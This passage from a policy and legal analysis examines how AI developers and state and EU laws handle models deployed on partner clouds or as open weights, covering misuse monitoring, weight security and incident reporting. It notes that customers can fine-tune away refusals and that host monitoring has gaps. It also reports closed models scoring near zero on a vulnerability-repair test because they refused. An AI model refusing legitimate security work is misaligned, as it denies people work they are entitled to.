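Cohere (2025) addresses partner platforms directly in its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, which it still lists among its *Legal Terms & Policies*. Where Cohere has "direct visibility" into how people use its models, it watches for attempts to get harmful output and cuts off abusive accounts. When customers run the models privately or on "third-party managed platforms", Cohere works with them so that they recognise "their responsibility for implementing appropriate monitoring controls".

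Anthropic's old clause on third-party environments left the work with Anthropic, whereas Cohere passes it to the customer.

This makes sense for a bank that installs a model for its own staff, because the bank controls the accounts and can read the logs. It works less well on a host-operated cloud, where the customer is the business using the model, not the host running it, and Cohere gives the host no task in this passage. The customer can monitor its own employees or users, but it won't report itself, and it can't see whether another customer is asking for malware.

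Cohere makes similar assumptions about customers in its risk assessment. It considers its models unlikely to be used to write malware in business settings, because employers typically control how staff use company tools. It acknowledges that the same model would pose different risks in a consumer chatbot. The risk on a cloud platform open to many small businesses could fall somewhere between the two.

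Cohere's chief scientist decides whether a model is ready for customers, under authority delegated by the chief executive. The "bright line" for release is that tests show no significant regression from earlier models. Cohere sets no threshold for biological weapons because it considers research on such dangers too immature. Model M would therefore trigger no special rule on Cohere's platform or another company's.

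Before significant releases, outside testers try to break into the software packages that contain the models, and Cohere supplies security fixes afterwards. Cohere lists model theft as a key risk during data preparation and training, but not during deployment, when customers may hold copies. The private package also includes fine-tuning tools, according to Cohere's documentation. A customer could use them to weaken a model's refusals, and Cohere would have no way to see this.

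Cohere publishes evaluation results and model documentation, but doesn't promise a separate account of each channel.

### Mistral's contracts

Mistral does not appear to have published a frontier safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have, and Mistral isn't among them. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) doesn't include it among the companies with new or updated frameworks. After the institute ranked Mistral last of nine companies, Mistral said the index didn't suit its approach, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. Mistral's published promises about partner clouds are therefore in its contracts and policies.

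Mistral's *Usage Policy* (2025) bans content related to weapons development, among other things. But the policy does not cover products "on the infrastructure of our partners", products on customers' own infrastructure, or Mistral's open-source models. By contrast, Anthropic's special rules for its most capable models apply on every cloud.

Mistral's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) fill some of the gap. Customers on partner clouds may not use the models unlawfully, and must follow the usage policy for audio products such as voice cloning, but the terms don't require anyone to look for misuse. Mistral says it has no access to the infrastructure or the customer's data. The cloud provider supplies the service and is the customer's "sole point of contact". Customers who turn off Mistral's output filters become solely responsible for what the model produces.

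Mistral also forbids customers to run vulnerability or penetration tests on its products without permission. A hospital that runs a Mistral model on its own servers is responsible for how its staff use the model, but needs permission to test it for vulnerabilities. Cohere, by contrast, offers to help customers with their own tests.

Mistral is more specific about the weights. A customer who has access to them must protect them at least as well as its own information of similar sensitivity, and must tell Mistral immediately about any theft. Mistral watermarks customers' copies so that it can trace them. A customer with poor security could still meet the protection requirement by protecting the weights just as poorly as its own information.

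Mistral can suspend access without notice if continued use could harm "anyone else", but it must give six months' notice before discontinuing a product for ordinary reasons. When the contract ends, customers must destroy the copies on their own infrastructure within seven days and certify that they did. If the customer bought the model through a reseller, Mistral may also send an outside auditor, at most once a year and with 30 business days' notice. An audit may reveal a copy someone kept, but it is far too slow to stop an attack.

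### Explicit and silent wording

| Text | Deciding words | Effect on a partner's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's framework | "third-party managed platforms" | The customer is responsible for monitoring |
| Mistral's usage policy | "on the infrastructure of our partners" | The policy doesn't apply |
| Meta's framework | "across our products" | Monitoring for cyber misuse may not apply |
| xAI's framework | "xAI systems" | xAI's power to revoke access probably doesn't apply |

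Mistral and Cohere name partner platforms but promise less there than on their own. Meta and xAI don't mention partner platforms, and their general promises to keep risk acceptable have no exception for them. That makes it easier to hold Meta and xAI to their frameworks, but harder for customers to decide what to monitor. A business using Grok through a host might assume that xAI is monitoring, whereas a Cohere customer knows that it must do so itself.

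### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them to machines that the developer doesn't know about. The developer can't read the prompts, close the accounts or recall the copies. Protecting the weights from theft no longer serves a purpose. Every safeguard must already be built into the model or depend on the goodwill of whoever runs it, and the decision to release is the developer's last chance to prevent misuse.

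| What the developer wants to do later | Host runs the model under contract | Customer holds the weights under contract | Weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for misuse | Possible if the host shares logs or investigates | Only if the customer shares logs | Not possible on others' machines |
| Block a new jailbreak | The host can update the filters | The customer can install an update | Anyone can ignore the update |
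| Cut off a user | The host can close the account | The developer can end the licence | Not possible |
| Withdraw the model | The host can switch it off | The developer can demand destruction of the copy | The developer can only remove its own download |

The options in the two middle columns exist only if the contract provides for them, and the customer's copy is harder to control than the host's. A certificate of destruction is weak evidence that a copy on an air-gapped server has been deleted. But the developer knows who received the copy and can take them to court.

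Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, was first hosted and then released as open weights in October 2026. On October 6, Mistral opened a public preview on its own infrastructure and said it would publish the weights by the end of the month. Until then, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities would test the model with reduced moderation. If they had found a serious problem, Mistral could still have limited access or withdrawn the preview. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on October 29. Three weeks of extra training had improved the model's coding and cyber-defence scores since the preview opened, so some of the testing must have been done on a less capable version than the one released.

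Under its framework, Meta first tests models on simple hacking exercises, such as those in the Cybench benchmark. If a model solves at least 75% of the exercises in any category within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and won't deploy it until it has completed harder tests, such as breaking into a network of several machines. Mistral Large 4 solves 93% of Cybench's 40 exercises, so Meta's framework would almost certainly have required the harder tests. Mistral may have run similar tests, but it had no published framework requiring them.

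Meta also applies tougher tests before it publishes a model's weights. It assumes attackers will retrain the model, and it trains the model on dangerous tasks itself to estimate the most an attacker could achieve. Its example standard for biological weapons relies on refusals, which someone with the weights can train away. Under that standard, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on one set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks. Meta says safeguards must withstand realistic attackers for the chosen kind of deployment, so a high-risk model that relied on refusals alone should fail the test for an open release. It would probably pass only if it had never learned the dangerous material or couldn't easily relearn it.

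Meta may soon have to apply these rules to Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (August 2026) reported that Meta planned to publish the model's weights. Meta gives moving a closed model to open weights as an example of a change that requires an updated preparedness report.

Developers have serious reasons to give up control of a model by releasing its weights. Meta argues that outsiders can then inspect the model's abilities. Mistral argues that a security team must not lose access to its model during an attack, and that closed models refuse legitimate work. On a test of reproducing a real software flaw and then fixing it, Mistral Large 4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. But a model that nobody can switch off helps attackers who download it as well as defenders.

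A host that offers an open model can still filter requests and suspend customers under its own rules, but it may monitor open models less closely, as AWS does with a few of OpenAI's on Bedrock. A suspended customer can also rent machines elsewhere and run the same weights. Suppose the developer of model M discovers a dangerous jailbreak on day 20. If M is available only through hosts under contract, the developer can ask each of them to switch it off. If the developer published M's weights on day 14, it can only warn people and make the next model safer.

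## How California, New York and the EU define deployment, and the compliance documents that follow

Few developers define deployment as carefully as Meta does, but the law now defines it for the most powerful models. Under California and New York law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, including by selling it through a cloud host. In the EU, the main duties depend on when a model first becomes available on the European market. All three laws can cover release through a partner's cloud, but most of the duties must be met at a model's first release, so adding a host two weeks later changes little about what the developer must do.

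### "Deploy" in California and New York

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, whether the third party will use, modify or copy the model or combine it with other software. The only exception is sharing a model "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

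New York copied the definition and the exception into its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act when it rewrote the law with *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026). The governor signed the new version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The rewritten law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state".

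In both states, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The company that trained it is a "frontier developer", and a "large" one if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Model M and its developer are assumed to exceed both thresholds.

The definition doesn't depend on how many people get the model or whether the developer announces it. An unannounced preview for 20 of a host's customers is a deployment if they use the model for their own work. Early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was almost certainly over the computing threshold, was also a deployment unless its main purpose was to evaluate the model. The meaning of "publicly deployed" in Anthropic's voluntary policy doesn't affect whether that access met the definition.

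The exception covers ordinary safety testing, such as a government institute testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release. It would probably also cover the platforms that Anthropic's contractors used without biological-weapons filters until April 2026, if the contractors were helping to develop or test Claude.

### Giving the weights to a host

Suppose M's developer sends the weights to the host on day 7, a week before the host starts selling the model. On a literal reading, this is already a deployment, because the host is a third party that copies M onto its servers and will use it to answer requests. The exception doesn't apply, because the host wants the weights so that it can sell access, and installing a model isn't developing it.

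The developer could reply that nobody can use M until day 14, and that the definition is about the people who will use a model, not deliveries between companies. Which reading is right makes no practical difference for M, because the developer has to publish its transparency report on day 0 anyway. It would matter if M launched on the developer's API and the host's cloud on the same day, because the host would need the weights some days earlier. On the literal reading, the developer would have to publish its report before sending them. Developers normally publish on launch day, so they presumably don't read the definition literally.

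The answer also depends on who runs the model. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs Claude on AWS hardware, so AWS stores the weights but has no right to use them. Anthropic deploys the model there only when it gives customers access. By contrast, a customer that installs the weights on its own machines receives the model both to use and to copy. When Google passes Gemini to its own cloud business, no third party is involved until outside customers get access.

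### The listing on day 14

Listing M on the host's cloud is a deployment by the developer, because it makes M available to thousands of businesses, all of them third parties. This is true even if the developer says that the host made M available, because the developer supplied M for that purpose. The developer's contracts usually reflect this. Anthropic, for example, wrote in an earlier version of its terms that it "offers certain Services through" Bedrock and Vertex AI, even though Amazon and Google manage those platforms.

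It doesn't require a new transparency report, however, because California and New York require one only for a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, and M is neither on day 14. If M launched on the host's cloud first, the report would be due by that launch. The developer would need a new report if it gave the host a substantially modified M. Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

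The host probably has no obligations under New York's or California's frontier AI law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that companies which only license, host or build on other companies' models aren't frontier developers under the RAISE Act. California defines the term the same way, so the conclusion should hold there too.

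The word "only" leaves some doubt about the largest hosts, because they also train models. Google trains Gemini and is almost certainly a large frontier developer. Both states require "a frontier developer" to publish a report before "deploying a new frontier model", without specifying that the developer must have trained that model. Under a literal reading, Google would have to publish a report whenever it began selling a new Claude model. SB 53 also directs courts to interpret it liberally.

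This reading is probably wrong, because a large developer's report must summarise the risk assessments it made under its own framework, which applies to its own models. It would also be odd if Google had to report on Claude but a host that trained no models did not. Still, neither legislature added the few words needed to rule the reading out.

New York's law has a similar ambiguity. A large frontier developer must file a statement with a new state office, naming its owners and contacts, before it deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The daily fine for not filing applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates such a model, which could include a host. But only large frontier developers have to file, so the fine most likely doesn't apply to hosts.

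### "Placing on the market" in the EU

The EU AI Act of 2024 defines a "deployer" as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, such as a hospital using a diagnostic tool. The duties of M's developer depend on a different term, "placing on the market", which means "the first making available" of a model on the EU market. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free.

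The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give examples of how a model can be placed on the market, including through an API, a cloud computing service, a public download, or a copy on a customer's own infrastructure. A cloud listing therefore counts if it is the first way European customers can get M. If they could already use the developer's API on day 0, the day-14 listing makes M available through another channel but doesn't place it on the market again.

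The order can change if a developer releases a model country by country. Suppose the developer opens its API only to American customers on day 0, and the host offers M to European customers on day 14. The host's listing then places M on the EU market, and the developer's European duties start that day.

Sending the weights to the host might be enough by itself to place M on the market. The Act covers supply "for distribution", and in EU product law a manufacturer usually places goods on the market when it first supplies them to a distributor. By analogy, M's market date could be the day the host received it for sale in Europe, even if no customer could use it yet. A copy sent only for testing wouldn't count, because the Act generally doesn't apply to testing before a model reaches the market.

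The duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer that uploads a model to another company's repository remains the provider. By the same logic, Anthropic is the provider of Claude on Bedrock. A host can become a provider if it modifies a model enough. As a guide, the Commission considers whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Microsoft's framework uses the same test for fine-tuned outside models.

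| Event | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts test M before release | Not a deployment | Not placing on the market |
| The developer sends M's weights to a host that will sell access | Probably a deployment | Possibly placing on the market, if M isn't on it yet |
| M opens on the developer's API on day 0 | A deployment that requires a report | Placing on the market, if European customers can use it |
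| M opens on the host's cloud on day 14 | A deployment, but no new report | Making available, but not a new placing on the market |
| Who owes the main duties | The company that trained M | The company that developed M and markets it under its name |

### Frameworks and reports

A large developer in California must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how the developer reviews its safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model". Because "deploy" includes sales through a host, a framework that covered this review only for the developer's own products would be incomplete. New York's wording is a little stricter, requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same subjects.

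But the states don't set a minimum standard for the safeguards. A developer could write only that it considers each model's distribution when choosing them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Lawmakers largely required what the leading developers already did, and kept the developers' vagueness about partners' clouds.

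Another required subject is security for "unreleased model weights". The better reading is that weights remain unreleased until outsiders can download them, since an API customer never receives them, though a developer might argue that M's weights are released once M is on sale. On the better reading, the developer must still describe how it protects the weights after day 14. A host's copy is harder to classify, because the developer has deliberately given the weights to another company. But it would be strange if sharing them with one host under contract freed the developer from describing how it secures them.

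The transparency report includes basic facts such as M's release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps it took under its framework. The developer can put all this in a system card, and doesn't have to list the clouds that sell M or explain who monitors each one. National Law Review lists the framework and the report among the duties already in effect in California.

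Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would harm security if published, so they could redact the terms of a contract with a host. They must describe and justify the redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These duties apply only to information that the developer put in the document.

The EU's AI Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These providers must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its "physical infrastructure", a phrase broad enough to include a host's data centres.

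Most large developers meet these duties through the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose safety chapter explains how to comply. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, so it has to show compliance another way. Signatories write a framework and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they place it on the market. The Code requires safeguards that suit a model's "release and distribution strategy", the phrase xAI borrowed for its own framework, so a developer that releases a model through hosts needs safeguards that work on their platforms.

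Signatories to the Code need to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to manage the risks. Mistral signed the Code, so it may have an unpublished framework that the AI Office has seen.

### Incidents and penalties

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
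| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline in the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can impose or seek it | The attorney general | The attorney general | The European Commission |

The deadlines depend on when the developer learns of an incident, which is a problem when the host keeps the logs. If AWS's staff found that someone had used a Claude model on Bedrock to plan an attack that killed people, Anthropic's 15 days to report it in California would start only when Anthropic discovered the incident. AWS could file a report itself, since SB 53 lets any member of the public do so, but it doesn't have to. A developer would need a contract that obliged the host to pass on such discoveries quickly. The EU's Code goes a little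 further by requiring signatories to make it easier for other companies and users to report serious incidents to them.

In the United States, a developer might not have to report the theft of weights from a host at all. In California and New York, unauthorised access to the weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If thieves copied M from the host's data centre, the developer would have no duty to report the theft under that rule until someone was hurt, which might be months later. Under the EU's Code, the developer would have five days to report a serious breach that exposed the weights.

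Large developers face American penalties if they fail to publish or report, make prohibited false statements, or break their own frameworks. These penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of the revenue threshold that defines a "large" developer. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has had the power to fine these providers since August 2026.

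New York also lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. If someone used a model on a host's cloud to plan an attack, the developer could blame the host's monitoring, but that argument wouldn't excuse the developer for breaking its own framework.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 states that it is both the company's framework under California's law and the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code. It doesn't mention New York.

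OpenAI doesn't repeat the statutory definition of "deploy" or give its own. It applies its process to covered models that it has "deployed externally" and, for some risks, to internal use. It doesn't name Azure, Bedrock or any other outside cloud.

The document still goes further than the voluntary Preparedness Framework in several ways. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, a far lower threshold than the voluntary framework sets for severe harm. It also adds harmful manipulation, such as large campaigns to influence an election.

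That addition makes the host's role more important. OpenAI says testing a model before release may be a poor way to deal with manipulation, and monitoring after release may be better. AWS keeps only flagged traffic from OpenAI's models on Bedrock, so if a political campaign used Astra there to write thousands of harmless-looking messages, nobody would have the full set to examine. OpenAI could meet its own standard only if AWS's classifiers were good at spotting manipulation or other safeguards made up for the gap.

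OpenAI also promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which "the justification may no longer hold". If the justification depends on investigating suspicious users, one such condition would be a host that can't investigate them. For models under EU law, OpenAI will update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. This rule, like xAI's, could cover a new host with weak monitoring.

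If M were OpenAI's model, the company would therefore have to update its report after day 14 if the host's arrangements undermined OpenAI's reasons for accepting the risk. Otherwise it would consider an update within six months and could decide against one if M's abilities hadn't materially changed. OpenAI would send the updated report to the AI Office but doesn't promise to publish it.

The security section has one sentence that could apply to a cloud host: "Physical security of hosting infrastructure is protected by access controls and inspections." OpenAI doesn't limit this to buildings it controls, so the natural reading includes the AWS data centres that host Astra's weights, and someone should be inspecting them. The rule on insiders is narrower. OpenAI screens and trains "personnel (employees and contractors)", which excludes AWS technicians unless "contractors" includes the staff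 of every company OpenAI has a contract with.

OpenAI is clearer about which of its companies is responsible. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of OpenAI's most powerful models in the EU. Neither role changes when customers use a model through a cloud partner. If a German company uses Astra through Bedrock, OpenAI Ireland is still the provider, even though AWS runs the model and the customer pays AWS.

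### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic keeps its legal duties out of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. It explains in a footnote that "catastrophic risk" in the policy has its plain meaning, not the meaning in laws such as SB 53. This makes it hard to argue that the policy implicitly uses California's definition of "deploy".

The main separate document is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic announced in December 2025 as its framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". It describes how Anthropic rates its models for each danger, chooses safeguards, protects model weights and responds to incidents. The announcement doesn't define "deploy" or mention partners' clouds.

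The compliance framework covers more dangers than the voluntary policy. It includes cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, none of which has its own threshold in version 3.4 of the policy. By July 2026, Anthropic had also listed harmful manipulation, which it hadn't mentioned in December. The EU's Code requires signatories to consider manipulation, which may be why Anthropic added it.

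This affects the preview of a model on a partner's cloud. Under the voluntary policy, a model whose main danger was its skill at cyberattacks might not need a Risk Report before it was "publicly deployed". SB 53 would require Anthropic to publish a transparency report by the time the partner's selected customers started using the model for their own work. The report would have to summarise any cyber risk assessment Anthropic made under the compliance framework.

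Anthropic also has less freedom to depart from the compliance framework than from the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report. SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow its published framework until it amends that framework, and to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

In the public summary of its safety commitments, Anthropic promises to require vendors that "store, process, or host Anthropic data or infrastructure" to accept extra security terms in their contracts, including independent audits. Model weights are a kind of data, so the rule could cover AWS's copies of Claude. But the promise appears in a list of rules for suppliers, and on Bedrock AWS resells Claude on its own infrastructure. The promise is therefore better evidence about companies that rent machines to Anthropic than about those that sell its models.

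### How the legal definition reaches a voluntary promise

The argument that California's definition binds a developer that never adopted it has four steps:

1. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it reviews safeguards before it decides to deploy a model.
2. In the statute, "deploy" includes making a model available through a host.
3. The developer presents a particular document as that framework and uses the word "deploy" in it.
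4. The developer must comply with the document, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't.

The argument is strong for OpenAI because it wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the statute. It would struggle to claim that "deployed externally" has a narrower meaning there than "deploy" has in the law. A narrower meaning would leave out some of the deployments the document has to cover, which could itself be a violation. Anthropic would face the same difficulty if its compliance framework used the word without defining it.

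The argument is much weaker for the voluntary policies. California defined "deploy" only for its own statute, and both companies keep their voluntary policies separate from their legal frameworks. Anthropic can therefore still read "publicly deployed" narrowly when it decides which models belong in a Risk Report. OpenAI separates its two frameworks less clearly. It writes that they "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it approves deployments. The attorney general could argue that this makes the approval process part of the legal framework. OpenAI would answer that referring readers to another document isn't a promise to follow it. OpenAI has the better argument because it calls the appendix "additional detail".

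False statements can create legal risk even in voluntary documents. California and New York both prohibit a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, wherever the statement appears. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that it had added monitoring to all tool-using inference in its external deployment. If OpenAI had known that the monitoring didn't run on Bedrock, the statement could have been unlawful even though no framework required it. The rule discourages OpenAI from overstating its monitoring but doesn't require it to monitor Bedrock.

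Even a binding framework is hard to enforce if its promises are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to determine whether a company had kept them. A framework that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, three times the median. OpenAI's promise of "appropriate" safeguards that take account of distribution is similarly vague. To show that OpenAI broke it on a host's cloud, the attorney general would have to prove that the safeguards there were inappropriate.

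Suppose the host stops running M's filters on day 60 because of a software fault, and the developer finds out on day 70. If the developer's framework says that filters check all of M's traffic, the developer has probably violated the framework and can't lawfully keep making that claim. If the framework promises only appropriate safeguards, the developer can argue that M's refusals were enough for the time being. Neither state requires an incident report unless the failure leads to serious harm. The host has broken no duty under either state's law, and its customers can't sue under the RAISE Act. In California, only the attorney general can seek the penalty.
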